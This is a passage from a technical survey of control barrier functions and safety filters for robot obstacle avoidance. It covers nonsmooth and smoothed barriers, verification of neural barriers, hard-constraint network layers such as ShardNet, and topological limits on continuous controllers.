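A filter that looks only at the smallest term can fail at such kinks. Suppose the robot is at (4.5, 4.4), near the top right corner of the room, and the original controller commands the velocity (2, 2). The right-hand wall is closer, so with γ = 1 the filter limits p1' to 0.5 and leaves p2' at 2. Soon the top wall is closer, so the filter limits p2' instead and p1' returns to 2. The filter keeps switching, and the robot moves along the diagonal at an average speed of about 1.25 in each coordinate. When it reaches the corner, the commands alternate between (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1), and the robot leaves the room.

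One remedy is to impose the condition for every active term, meaning every term that attains the minimum. The Clarke generalised gradient replaces the missing gradient with the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby gradients. *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) applies this to the minimum of finitely many functions and collects the gradients of all the active ones. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the theory to nested minima and maxima. If a formula contains only minima or only maxima of smooth functions, the weighted averages of the active gradients are exactly the generalised gradient. In a mixed formula, these averages may include extra directions, so a test that uses them all is still safe but may be too strict.

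A robot is almost never exactly at a tie when its controller samples, so a program also has to include terms that are nearly active. For the walls, giving each term its own constraint is simpler, because the constraints p1' ≤ 5 − p1 and p2' ≤ 5 − p2 apply everywhere and never switch. Separate constraints do not work for the faces of the block, since the robot cannot be on all four sides at once. Near a corner of the block, *Optimal Safety for Constrained Differential Inclusions using Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses the worse of the two active terms and blends the transition with sine and cosine functions to prevent a jump in the command.

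### Smoothing, and the side on which it errs

The other remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth function. The usual choice is log-sum-exp,

L = (1/β) ln(e^(βa1) + … + e^(βaN)),

where a1 to aN are the terms and β sets the sharpness. If m is the largest term, the sum is at least e^(βm), because it includes that term, and at most N·e^(βm), because no term is larger. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

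m ≤ L ≤ m + ln(N)/β.

For the four faces of the block and β = 10, the error is at most ln(4)/10 = 0.139.

L is never below the true maximum, so it can be positive at a point inside the block, where the maximum is negative. At (0.95, 0.95), the true value is −0.05 but L is about 0.02, and a filter that uses L would let the robot pass through the corner of the block. Subtracting 0.139 from L gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the filter then accepts only safe states, but the robot can no longer use a strip about 0.139 wide along each face. For this block, a smaller shift of ln(2)/10, or about 0.07, is enough because at most two faces can tie at the boundary.

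The smoothed minimum −(1/β) ln(Σ e^(−βa)) never exceeds the true minimum, so it errs on the side of safety, but it can exclude narrow passages. With β = 10, it excludes any corridor less than 0.139 wide.

Log-sum-exp overestimates the maximum, and whether that error is dangerous depends on how the safe set is defined. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) defines it as the states where the largest of several functions is at most 1. Replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp makes this set smaller, so it still contains only safe states and no shift is needed. *Safety for Time-Varying Parameterized Sets Using Control Barrier Function Methods* (2025) raises the threshold by ln(N)/β when it needs a smooth set that contains the original.

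*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) builds a single smooth barrier instead of using the minimum or maximum directly, since both may lack a gradient. In its simulated example, the smooth barrier stays below the true maximum. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) likewise requires the smoothed set to lie inside the safe set, and lists other functions that could replace log-sum-exp. One, mellowmax, averages the exponentials instead of adding them, which subtracts ln(N)/β automatically.

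### When the input is an acceleration

For the double integrator, the barrier h = p1 − 1 for the right face of the block has the derivative h' = v1, which does not depend on the input u1. If the robot is already moving too fast towards the block, no input can change v1 at that instant, so the controller cannot satisfy the barrier condition.

A higher-order barrier function applies the condition twice. Wei, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives via Differentiable Optimization*, give the general definition. For the block, it starts with

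ψ = h' + α1·h = v1 + α1(p1 − 1)

and requires ψ' ≥ −α2·ψ. Since ψ' = u1 + α1·v1, the input now appears, and the condition becomes

u1 ≥ −(α1 + α2)v1 − α1·α2(p1 − 1).

If both h and ψ are non-negative at the start, they stay non-negative, provided the controller can always supply the required input.

That proviso matters when acceleration is limited. With α1 = α2 = 1, a robot at p1 = 3 moving left at speed 2 has ψ = 0 and needs u1 ≥ 2. If its acceleration limit is 1, it cannot meet this requirement, although full braking would stop it exactly at the block. With α1 = 0.5, the robot can satisfy the condition at speeds up to 2, but at speed 2 it must stay 4 units from the block, twice its stopping distance. The braking limits from the section on the boundary condition avoid this compromise because they are based on the true stopping distance.

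Smoothing can also require impossible accelerations. Suppose the robot is at (4, 4) with velocity (1, −1), and one barrier with β = 10 combines the right-hand and top walls. The smoothed minimum bends sharply where the two distances are equal, which contributes −10 to its second derivative. With α1 = α2 = 1, the condition then requires an acceleration of about 9 away from the walls, whereas braking at 1 is enough if each wall has its own constraint.

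The distance to a block causes a similar problem. Beside a face, distance grows linearly, but beyond a corner it is the distance to that corner, so its level curves are arcs. When a robot moving straight up at speed 1 passes (2, 1), it crosses between these regions and the second derivative of its distance jumps by 1. Wei and colleagues show the resulting jumps in the command for a round robot avoiding a square of side 2, the same size as our block. They replace distance with the factor by which one shape must grow before it touches the other. This factor is smooth enough for higher-order conditions if the functions that describe the shapes are smooth enough and at least one of the shapes is strictly curved. They tested the method on a real robot arm.

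### Keeping the exact shape of a polytope

So far the robot has been a point or a disc. *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) builds a barrier for two convex polygons. Two such polygons are separate if all the vertices of one lie beyond some edge of the other. For each edge, the barrier takes the minimum signed distance to the other polygon's vertices, counted as positive beyond the edge, and then takes the maximum over all edges. If a square robot of half-width 0.3 is centred at (1.5, 0), its nearest vertices are 0.2 beyond the right face of the block, so the barrier is 0.2.

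Another approach uses a small quadratic program to find the closest points of the two shapes, then places a supporting plane at the obstacle's closest point, perpendicular to the line joining the two points. This gives one linear constraint without rounding any corners.

Liu, Huang and Belta (2026), in *Iterative Convex Optimization with Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance among Polytopes*, use these planes to plan several steps ahead. Using the exact distance directly would make the problem non-convex, because the closest points depend on the positions being planned. They therefore fix the planes along a trial trajectory, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat until the trajectory converges, much as Jain and Linares did for the docking spacecraft. The barrier condition takes its discrete-time form, h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(k), so with γ = 0.1 the robot can lose at most a tenth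 of its remaining margin in one step.

The method handles an L-shaped robot by treating it as a union of convex pieces. Planning 12 steps ahead took about 23 milliseconds per time step in two dimensions, and planning 24 steps took about 59. A three-dimensional version took 14 milliseconds for 12 steps, less than in two dimensions because fewer obstacles were within range.

However, the planes come from the previous trial trajectory, and the program approximates the robot's rotation linearly. Liu and colleagues suggest a small margin to cover these errors but set it to zero in their experiments. They leave a formal guarantee to future work.

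A network can also learn the clearance between a complicated robot and its surroundings. In *Learning Safety for Obstacle Avoidance via Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Huang and Belta (2025) train one to predict it from the robot's position and heading. If no point of the robot moves farther than the clearance d during a step, the robot cannot hit anything between samples. Their controller enforces this limit by keeping the point farthest from the robot's reference point within a ball of radius d around its position at the start of the step. That point moves most when the robot turns.

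The argument fails if the network overestimates the distance d, and there is no strict bound on the network's error. Even the training data err slightly on the unsafe side, because they come from distances between sample points on the two outlines, and these distances are never smaller than the true one.

### What a neural barrier function has to satisfy

Finding a barrier by hand is difficult for systems with many states, so researchers also train networks to represent h. A trained network is only a candidate. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, set out what a verifier must prove:

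1. The network's output is negative at every forbidden state, so the set where h ≥ 0 lies inside the safe set.
2. At every state where h ≥ 0, some admissible input satisfies the barrier condition.

If the system has to be safe from a given set of starts, h must also be non-negative on all of them.

When each input has its own upper and lower limit, the best choice is to set each one to whichever limit increases h faster. If the controller is fixed, the verifier substitutes the controller's command for this choice and checks the closed loop.

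### Exact verification piece by piece

When h is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant on each affine piece. Ren and colleagues need to test only the pieces that contain a face of the boundary of the set where h ≥ 0 (see the section on boundary checks).

Their program finds these pieces without listing all the others. It takes one point where h is positive and one where h is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates a piece on the boundary. It then follows the boundary from piece to piece, searching each one for a boundary point where the dynamics reduce h. For linear dynamics, this search is a linear program. For nonlinear dynamics, the program first searches for such a point by optimisation and, if it finds none, uses the solver dReal to try to prove that none exists.

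The search is certain to find every relevant piece if the boundary is connected. The boundary of our room is disconnected because the walls and the block do not touch. A search that starts at a wall never reaches the block, so the program could certify a barrier that fails there. With obstacles, the search therefore needs a starting point on each separate part of the boundary.

| States | Hidden units | Time | Result |
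|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 layers of 96 | 13 minutes | Disproved |
| 3 | 2 layers of 96 | 5.5 hours | Proved |
| 4 | 2 layers of 24 | 6.3 hours | Disproved |
| 6 | 1 layer of 20 | 5.5 hours | Proved |
| 6 | 2 layers of 12 | 8.6 hours | Disproved |

Ren and colleagues settled all 24 of their test cases. An earlier exact method ran out of memory on several of the larger ones.

Places where pieces meet need an extra check when the control input has not yet been fixed. Each piece may have an admissible input there, but a continuous controller needs one input that works for all of them. *SEEV* (2024), another exact verifier for ReLU barriers, checks the pieces first and then these meeting places, which it calls hinges.

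### Bounds on the gradient

Vertovec and colleagues use bounds, which also work for smooth networks such as those with tanh units. The barrier condition involves h and its gradient, so their program has to bound both.

The gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and its entries involve products of uncertain numbers. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ ay + bx − ab, a lower bound that is linear in x and y. The program applies such inequalities, known as McCormick relaxations, layer by layer, and again when it multiplies the gradient by the dynamics.

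The program does this on small simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. If the bounds on a simplex prove neither safety nor a violation, it cuts the simplex's longest edge in half and tries again. It processes many simplices together on a graphics card.

A network with two layers of 64 units took 1.7 seconds to verify, compared with 635 seconds using dReal. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. Size does not reliably predict difficulty, since another network with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and required just over three million simplices.

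### Reusing one barrier for every obstacle

A barrier verified for one particular room has to be rebuilt and verified again if an obstacle moves. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train a neural barrier for a single round obstacle, using coordinates relative to it, such as distance and approach speed. The safety filter then evaluates the same network once per obstacle and imposes one constraint for each.

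A barrier function in coordinates relative to an obstacle works only if those coordinates contain enough information to predict how they will change, or if the verifier assumes the worst case for whatever is missing. For example, a small aircraft with upward thrust can brake with its engine when it approaches an obstacle from above, but from below it can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. In 65 approaches from below where braking could have prevented a collision, there were 16 collisions when the barrier function omitted the obstacle's direction and 5 when it included it.

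Bhave and Khound also compared their barriers with a higher-order barrier based on distance. They started each vehicle 288 times, close to an obstacle and moving towards it, and counted the starts that each barrier classified as safe.

| Barrier | Double integrator: classified safe | Of these, collided | Aircraft: classified safe | Of these, collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 187 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
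| Higher-order, α1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Higher-order, α1 = 2 | 80 | 0 | 138 | 26 |
| Higher-order, α1 = 4 | 205 | 0 | 235 | 84 |

For the double integrator, the hand-designed barrier with α1 = 4 is the better choice. For the aircraft, the learned barrier is more reliable because the distance formula does not account for the need to tilt before braking sideways.

Bhave and Khound verified the barrier condition statistically. For the double integrator, they placed small boxes at random in the space of relative coordinates and used bounds to check the condition throughout each box. They certified 35 percent of boxes with sides of 0.1 and 99.6 percent with sides of 0.00125. For a drone with 12 states, they checked only individual points.

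The theory also assumes that control is continuous and that one input can satisfy the constraints for all obstacles, but the controller acted only every 0.05 seconds. With the barrier and filter alone, the drone collided in 5 of 576 runs that started from rest. It had no collisions when the controller also simulated each command before using it and braked if necessary.

### Thousands of states, for one kind of safe set

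In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a 13,659-state network of oscillators in 787 seconds. They also certified a 1,000-state traffic model in which the density on every stretch of road must stay at or below 40.

The method relies on monotonicity, which means that raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. For example, more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. The method trains a barrier that is also monotone, with low values for safe states and high values for unsafe ones. To check a whole box of states, the program needs only the box's lowest and highest corners. If the barrier is low enough one step after the highest corner, it is low enough one step after every other state in the box.

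Their theorem that a safe monotone system always has such a barrier requires the unsafe set to be upper-closed, meaning that if a state is unsafe, so is every state that is at least as large in all coordinates. An upper limit on density gives an unsafe set of this kind, but an obstacle in the middle of a room does not. A monotone barrier that is high on our block must also be high everywhere above and to the right of the block's lower left corner. This rules out 32 of the 96 square units of safe floor, including the top right corner of the room.

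## Building the constraint into the controller

Most of the methods so far check a controller after training. A designer can instead end the network with a layer that corrects its output. The earlier layers compute a command, and the last layer replaces it with the nearest command that leads to a safe next state. This network satisfies the constraint before and throughout training, so training only has to improve performance. A safety filter makes the same kind of correction, but designers usually add it to a finished controller, which has not been trained to account for the correction.

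### When the allowed commands form a convex set

Projecting a point onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in the set. Suppose the single-integrator robot holds each velocity command for one second, so its next position is p + u. At (4, 0) in the empty room, the command (3, 1) would take it to (7, 1), beyond the wall. The nearest allowed command is (1, 1), which takes it to (5, 1). The allowed commands form a box here, so the layer can project a command by clipping each coordinate.

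For a single inequality a·u ≤ b, the projection is

u − a · max(0, a·u − b) / ‖a‖².

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs, where the first must be at least as large as the second. The formula changes (3, 5) to (4, 4).

With several inequalities, the layer solves a quadratic program that minimises the squared distance from u to the proposed command subject to Au ≤ b. If the allowed set is convex and not empty, there is exactly one solution. Software can also calculate how this solution changes with the proposed command, which training needs to adjust the earlier layers.

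Min and Azizan found a formula that replaces the solver when no row of A is a linear combination of the others. It moves the output onto the boundary of each violated constraint and leaves a·u unchanged for each satisfied one. The result satisfies every constraint but is not always the allowed point nearest the original output. With the limits u1 ≤ 5 and u1 + u2 ≤ 4, the formula changes (5, 1) to (5, −1), although (4, 0) is also allowed and is closer.

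The correction never moves a network's output farther from that of a safe controller, because projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it farther from any point of that set. If the uncorrected network is within 0.01 of a safe target controller at every state, the corrected one is too. Min and Azizan use bounds of this kind to prove that networks with their layers can still approximate any target that satisfies the constraints.

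They tested the formula on a vehicle that has to avoid two elliptical obstacles at low cost:

| Controller | Average cost | Largest accumulated violation | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 158 | 0.23 ms |
| Network trained with penalties for violations | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 ms |
| Network with the correction layer | 519 | 0 | 2.71 ms |
| Standard controller with a safety filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

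The filter only keeps each command close to the standard controller's, while training through the layer minimises the cost of whole trajectories.

The obstacles make the set of safe positions non-convex, but in continuous time a barrier condition is linear in the command, so the allowed commands at each state still form a convex set. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2026) points out that the shape of this set of commands determines whether the correction is a convex problem. In discrete time, the constraint applies to the next position p + u, so the block leaves a hole in the set of allowed commands.

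Projection can also slow training. If a wall requires p1 ≤ 5, proposals of 7 and 9 both become 5, so a small change to either has no effect on the output. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes this loss of training signal and proposes a layer that instead maps outputs into the interior of the allowed set.

Not every "hard" constraint layer satisfies its constraints exactly. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the projection by alternating between two simpler sets. After finitely many rounds, the output satisfies the equations exactly but may still violate an inequality slightly. *HardNet++* (2026) handles nonlinear constraints, but its outputs reach the allowed set only in the limit and under certain assumptions. *SOC-Net* (2026) covers convex limits on the length of a vector, such as a top speed, and its output is always allowed,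 even if its solver stops early. With an inexact layer, a designer who needs a proof has to tighten the constraints by a bound on the remaining error.

### Ties around an obstacle

The safe points nearest the centre of the block are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each 1 unit away. Elsewhere on the block's diagonals, two safe points tie for nearest.

Every non-convex region has such ties, whatever the shape of the obstacles. In Euclidean space, every point has a unique nearest point in a closed, non-empty set if and only if the set is convex. *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions* (2026) calls this the Bunt–Kritikos–Motzkin theorem and dates the first proofs to the 1930s. Convexity rules out ties because if a convex set had two points nearest to q, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be closer to q. Changing how we measure distance may not help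 either, because Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*, prove a similar result for a wider family of measures that includes squared distance.

The correction can jump when several allowed commands are equally close to the network's proposal. Suppose the robot is at (−2, 0) and the network proposes (2, 0), which leads to the centre of the block. The commands (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0) are equally close to this proposal. A proposal of (2, 0.01) is corrected to (2, 1), while (2, −0.01) is corrected to (2, −1), so a tiny change in the network's output reverses the robot's sideways motion. All four commands lead to allowed positions, but all except (1, 0) take the robot through the block between samples.

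A filter can avoid the choice among the four by picking a side based on the robot's current position. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025) uses a half-space at the obstacle's point nearest to the robot, as in the section on obstacles. Finding the closest command that keeps the next state in that half-space is then a convex problem.

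For a polytope, Paredes Salazar and colleagues pick the face that the robot is farthest beyond and limit how much of that margin it can lose in one step, so they don't need to search for the nearest point. At (−2, 0), the robot is 1 unit beyond the left face and on the obstacle's side of the other three. If it may use up the whole margin, the filter changes the command (2, 0) to (1, 0). The robot's positions before and after the step are both on or beyond the same face, so it is also safe between samples.

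The filter can select a different face at every step without affecting safety, because each step ends in an allowed position whichever face it uses. However, it blocks some safe moves. At (−2, 1.5), the robot could safely move 2 units to the right above the block, but it is farther beyond the left face than the top one, so the filter selects the left face and stops the robot at (−1, 1.5). The robot can continue over the block on the next step. As with any barrier condition, the guarantee assumes that a suitable command exists at every state.

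### ShardNet, step by step

Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, keep all the safe pieces available and train a network to choose among them. Their method has six steps:

1. Start from a controlled invariant set written as a union of polytopes. For the single-integrator robot, the four rectangles around the block are enough.
2. Pull the set back through the dynamics to find every pair of state and command that leads into it. If z stands for the pair (x, u) and the next state is Cz + d, then the requirement Ax⁺ ≤ b becomes ACz ≤ b − Ad. This is again a list of linear inequalities. If the dynamics have several affine pieces, the program does this for every combination of a piece and a polytope.
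3. Insert the current state into these inequalities. Only the command is still unknown, so each list now describes a polytope of safe commands, which may be empty. Chung and Kousik call this slicing.
4. Let an ordinary network, the base network, propose a command.
5. Let a second network, the classifier, estimate the distance from the proposal to each polytope. The program converts these estimates into scores. A polytope that already contains the proposal scores 0, an empty one scores 1, and the rest score somewhere in between.
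6. Project the proposal onto the polytope with the lowest score.

The first two steps take place before the controller runs, and the others at every time step.

Suppose the robot is at (−2, 0), its speed in each coordinate is at most 2.5, and the base network proposes (2, 0.2):

| Next position | Safe commands | Nearest to (2, 0.2) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the block | u1 from −2.5 to 1, u2 from −2.5 to 2.5 | (1, 0.2) | 1 |
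| Above it | u1 from 1 to 2.5, u2 from 1 to 2.5 | (2, 1) | 0.8 |
| Below it | u1 from 1 to 2.5, u2 from −2.5 to −1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 |
| Right of it | None | None | None |

A well-trained classifier chooses the polytope for positions above the block. A badly trained one might choose the polytope for positions below it, but the robot would still end the step in an allowed position. Every polytope that the classifier can choose contains only safe commands, so Chung and Kousik can prove safety for any weights in either network. The proof relies on every non-empty polytope scoring strictly less than 1. In computer arithmetic, a large distance estimate can round the score up to exactly 1, so a program should exclude empty polytopes explicitly.

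A bad classifier does affect performance. If the layer always projects onto the nearest polytope, the corrected command is at most twice as far from any given safe command as the proposal was, so a network that closely imitates a safe controller still imitates it closely after the correction. If the classifier picks a distant polytope, the correction may turn a slightly unsafe proposal into a very different command.

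The guarantee covers only the sampled states, and the straight path from (−2, 0) to (0, 1) cuts through the block. The same-face rule from the section on obstacles prevents such crossings. The rule describes a union of polytopes in the pair (p, u), so ShardNet can enforce it. At (−2, 0), the rule allows only commands that keep the robot to the left of the block.

ShardNet also needs at least one non-empty polytope at every state it may reach. For most systems, this requires first computing a controlled invariant set, and Chung and Kousik say this is why they tested on simple systems. They also assume that the piecewise affine model is exact. With disturbances, the second step has to aim for a smaller set. If no safe command exists, every polytope scores 1, so the program detects the problem immediately, but it then needs a backup controller.

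### Letting a linear program choose the piece

*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) presented a layer for training networks under hard constraints given as unions of convex sets. It appeared a month before ShardNet, which Chung and Kousik describe as the first network architecture that can train under such constraints. The DisjunctiveNet layer uses a linear program to choose the convex set and the output together, so it needs no classifier, but it is not designed to keep a closed loop inside an invariant set.

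In Pal and Li's example, the output must lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, and the network proposes 4.5. The convex hull of the two intervals contains 4.5, so projecting onto the hull would leave the proposal unchanged. Pal and Li therefore add a second coordinate, the distance to the proposal, before taking the convex hull. The nearest allowed points are 3, at distance 1.5, and 7, at distance 2.5. On the line between these two points, the output 4.5 has a distance coordinate of 1.875. The linear program minimises the distance coordinate, so it returns 3.

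If the proposal is 5, the two intervals tie at distance 2, as does every output between 3 and 7, including unsafe ones. The guarantee therefore holds only if the solver returns a corner of the feasible set, as the simplex method does. The output also jumps from 3 to 7 as the proposal passes 5. Pal and Li compute training gradients from a smoothed version of the problem and use the exact version for the output.

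When several rules each offer alternatives, the exact layer has to consider every combination. Pal and Li also tested a smaller version that takes the convex hull of each rule separately, but it can return outputs that break the rules.

### Repairing the weights instead

A designer can also keep the network's structure and adjust its weights until a verifier accepts it. Chung and Kousik did this in 2025 with hybrid zonotopes, the exact sets from the section on reachability. A yes-or-no verdict provides no gradient for training, so they measure how badly the controller fails. They scale the set of starting states by a factor r and find the smallest value, r*, at which some starting state leads to a forbidden state. If r* is greater than 1, the controller is safe from every state in the original set, and the loss, 1 − r*, is negative.

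For example, suppose the starting states run from −1 to 1, the closed loop doubles the state at each step, and values of 1.5 or more are forbidden. The scaled set, from −r to r, first leads to a forbidden value at r* = 0.75, so the loss is 0.25. If training reduces the multiplier from 2 to 1.4, r* rises to 1.07 and the loss falls to −0.07.

Computing r* exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose answer may not change when the weights change slightly. The method therefore trains on a relaxed problem, which allows the binary variables to take fractional values, and runs an exact check every five iterations to decide when to stop.

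Chung and Kousik used this method to make a non-convex set, the union of two polytopes, forward invariant for a double integrator with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The controller had only three hidden neurons, and training took 625 iterations and about 13 seconds. Training was very sensitive to its settings, and too high a learning rate prevented it from finding a safe controller. A failed training run does not show whether any safe controller exists.

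In a separate test with convex sets and 240 neurons, each iteration took about 12 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the gradient. The exact check took 0.3 seconds.

### Imitating an unsafe controller

Chung and Kousik reused the double integrator and its non-convex safe set to compare ShardNet with repair. Each controller had to imitate u = −2p − v, which sometimes leaves the set. The loss is the mean squared difference from this target over 10,000 sampled states:

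| Controller | Imitation loss | Stays in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only to imitate | 0.000008 | No |
| The same network after repair | 0.8 | Yes |
| ShardNet | 0.3 | Yes |

Repair alternated safety training with further imitation training, and the two goals competed. ShardNet was safe from the start, so its training could focus on imitation.

No safe controller can reach a loss of zero here, because the target's command is unsafe at some states. At each of those states, the loss is at least the squared distance from the target's command to the nearest safe command. A network that copies the target exactly and then projects onto the nearest polytope achieves this minimum everywhere. The plain network already copies the target almost perfectly, so this experiment cannot show much benefit from training through the layer. Min and Azizan's vehicle is better evidence of that benefit.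 Some of the gap between 0.8 and 0.3 may also be due to size, since the repaired controller has only three hidden neurons, while ShardNet adds a solver and a classifier with two layers of 20 neurons.

### Learned safe sets with thousands of pieces

When a controlled invariant set cannot be computed, a network can learn one. Chung and Kousik train a ReLU network Q(x, u) that is meant to be zero or negative only when the state x is allowed and the command u leads to a state from which the system can stay safe. Because Q is piecewise affine, the pairs with Q ≤ 0 form a union of polytopes, and ShardNet can slice this union directly.

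Before anyone relies on Q, a verifier must prove that for every state-command pair with Q ≤ 0, the state is allowed and some command u' at the next state also gives Q ≤ 0. The second condition is hard to prove because it requires a suitable command to exist for every such pair. Chung and Kousik train a helper network to output u' and use a mixed-integer program to look for a pair where that command fails. The helper may simply have missed a command that works, so they then compute the best u' exactly. If the best u' works, they retrain the helper, and otherwise they retrain Q.

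An earlier method changed Q after every suspected violation, which made the safe set unnecessarily small. On a double integrator, with 64 hidden units in Q, the new method produced a verified set three times as large and took 113 iterations instead of 444. The search only looks for next values of at least a small positive ε, so it does not rule out next values between 0 and ε.

Chung and Kousik then trained ShardNet controllers on three versions of Q: the original, one repaired by the earlier method and one repaired by theirs. The number of polytopes ranged from 5,325 to 13,251. They ran each controller from 3,000 starting points for ten steps. There were no violations with the two repaired versions, which had been verified. With the unverified original, 0.667 percent of the runs broke the safety constraint, and in 0.167 percent the layer found no command that satisfied Q ≤ 0. Longer runs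 might fail more often.

Projection makes errors in Q matter more because it puts corrected commands on the boundary Q = 0, where a learned function is most likely to be wrong. Requiring Q ≤ −ε instead adds a margin but does not replace a proof.

### Run-time cost and the size of the tests

A repaired network needs no extra computation at run time, since only its weights have changed. ShardNet must score every polytope and then solve a projection problem at each step. Chung and Kousik identify the projection as the bottleneck and suggest replacing the polytopes with half-spaces, so that the short formula for one inequality is enough. This would suit the outside of an obstacle, which is already a union of half-spaces, but the walls of the room would still add inequalities that must hold at the same time.

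Pal and Li measured how long their layer takes to run on a simulated cooling system. An ordinary network took less than a microsecond per output, and the exact layer took 29 milliseconds. A controller that acts every 50 milliseconds would spend more than half of each interval on the correction.

Both ShardNet experiments use a double integrator with two state coordinates and one input. With one input, each polytope of safe commands is an interval, so a program could find the nearest safe command by comparing endpoints, without a classifier or a solver. The classifier would be more useful with several inputs and many polytopes, but the experiments do not test that case.

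Larger systems are difficult mainly because of the computation needed before the controller runs. The number of polytopes can grow quickly with the number of obstacles and state coordinates, and the classifier needs one output per polytope. Training it also requires computing the distance from each sample to every non-empty polytope. With 3,500 samples and 13,251 polytopes, this could require up to 46 million small quadratic programs, even for a system with one input.

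## What a continuous controller cannot do in a region with holes

A ReLU network is a continuous function, so it gives nearly the same command in two states that are close together. In a room with an obstacle in the middle, continuity makes some tasks impossible, however well the network is trained.

Suppose the goal is at (3, 0), to the right of the block, and a continuous controller must bring the robot there from every point on the safe floor. Place starting points on a ring around the block and let them move for the same length of time. Points that start close together stay close together, so they still form a ring, and since none of them may enter the block, the ring still goes around it. If every point reached the goal, the whole ring would eventually lie in a small disc around (3, 0), where it could not go around the block. From at least one starting point, the robot must therefore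 hit the block or never reach the goal.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the starting states surround an obstacle and the goal region can shrink to a point, no continuous controller both avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal in time from every starting state.

The robot can stay safe by standing still. The conflict arises only when it must also reach the goal from every starting point.

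### Counting resting points

A resting point is a state where the closed-loop velocity is zero. The number and type of resting points depend on the region's Euler characteristic, a whole number determined by its shape.

The Euler characteristic of a region in the plane is corners − edges + faces, counted after dividing the region into faces. The result is the same for every division. The empty room has four corners, four edges and one face, which gives 1. Removing an obstacle from the interior takes away a face but leaves its edges and corners, because the robot may touch them. A room with k separate interior obstacles therefore has Euler characteristic 1 − k, which is 0 for our room with one obstacle.

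The index of an isolated resting point is the number of anticlockwise turns the velocity makes as you go once anticlockwise around a small circle centred on the point.

| Resting point | Index |
|---|---|
| Attracts all nearby states | +1 |
| Repels all nearby states | +1 |
| Saddle: attracts along one line and repels along another | −1 |

If the velocity in a planar region points inward on the whole boundary and there are finitely many resting points, the indices of those points add up to the region's Euler characteristic. This is the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which in its classical form assumes a smooth boundary. *Periodic and stationary solutions of nonlinear evolution equations* (Ćwiszewski, 2013) describes an extension to a class of sets that may have corners, and our room belongs to that class.

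If the goal is a stable resting point, its index is +1, so the indices of the other resting points must add up to −k. With one block they add up to −1, so there is at least one other resting point, and a robot that starts there never reaches the goal.

In the best case, that point is a single saddle on the far side of the block from the goal. Only starting positions on a curve lead to it, and a curve has no area, so a robot that starts at random almost certainly reaches the goal. A robot that starts near the curve takes longer, however. If its distance from the curve doubles every second, a robot that starts 1 mm away needs about ten seconds to get 1 m away. A robot with a deadline will therefore miss it from a thin strip of starting positions around the curve.

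### Systems that cannot rest

The same topology can prevent any continuous controller from keeping a system safe if the system cannot stop. In *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, de Sa and Ames (2026) prove that, on a closed, bounded set with a smooth boundary and a non-zero Euler characteristic, a continuous closed-loop velocity that never points outward on the boundary must be zero somewhere in the set.

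When the velocity points strictly inward, this result follows from the Poincaré–Hopf theorem. When it is only tangent in places, adding a small inward velocity gives a sum that has a resting point. As the added velocity shrinks to zero, a subsequence of these resting points converges to a point of the set where the original velocity is zero.

Their example is the system x' = x + u in the plane, where u must have length exactly 1 and the safe set is the unit disc.

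1. At a boundary point x, the outward speed is x·(x + u) = 1 + x·u. This is zero if u = −x and positive for every other admissible input, so each boundary point has exactly one safe input.
2. A safe controller must therefore equal −x on the whole circle. If we treat u itself as a velocity, it points straight inward there.
3. The disc has Euler characteristic 1, so a continuous u would have to be zero somewhere in the disc. But u always has length 1, so no continuous controller is safe.

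A discontinuous controller that applies u = −x/|x| away from the centre and any admissible input at the centre is safe. If inputs shorter than 1 were allowed, the continuous controller u = −x would also be safe. Here the hole is in the set of inputs, as with the drone that cannot reduce its thrust below a minimum.

The function 1 − |x|² is a control barrier function for this system, so a control barrier function does not guarantee that a safe continuous controller exists. De Sa and Ames show that a smooth safe controller exists if the velocity depends continuously on the state and linearly on the input, the input is unlimited, and at every state some input satisfies the barrier condition as a strict inequality.

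The result applies to a robot that can turn instantly but always moves at speed 1. No continuous controller can keep it in the empty room, because its velocity is never zero. Oddly, adding one block makes the task possible, because the robot can circle the block forever. With two blocks, the Euler characteristic is −1 and the task is impossible again.

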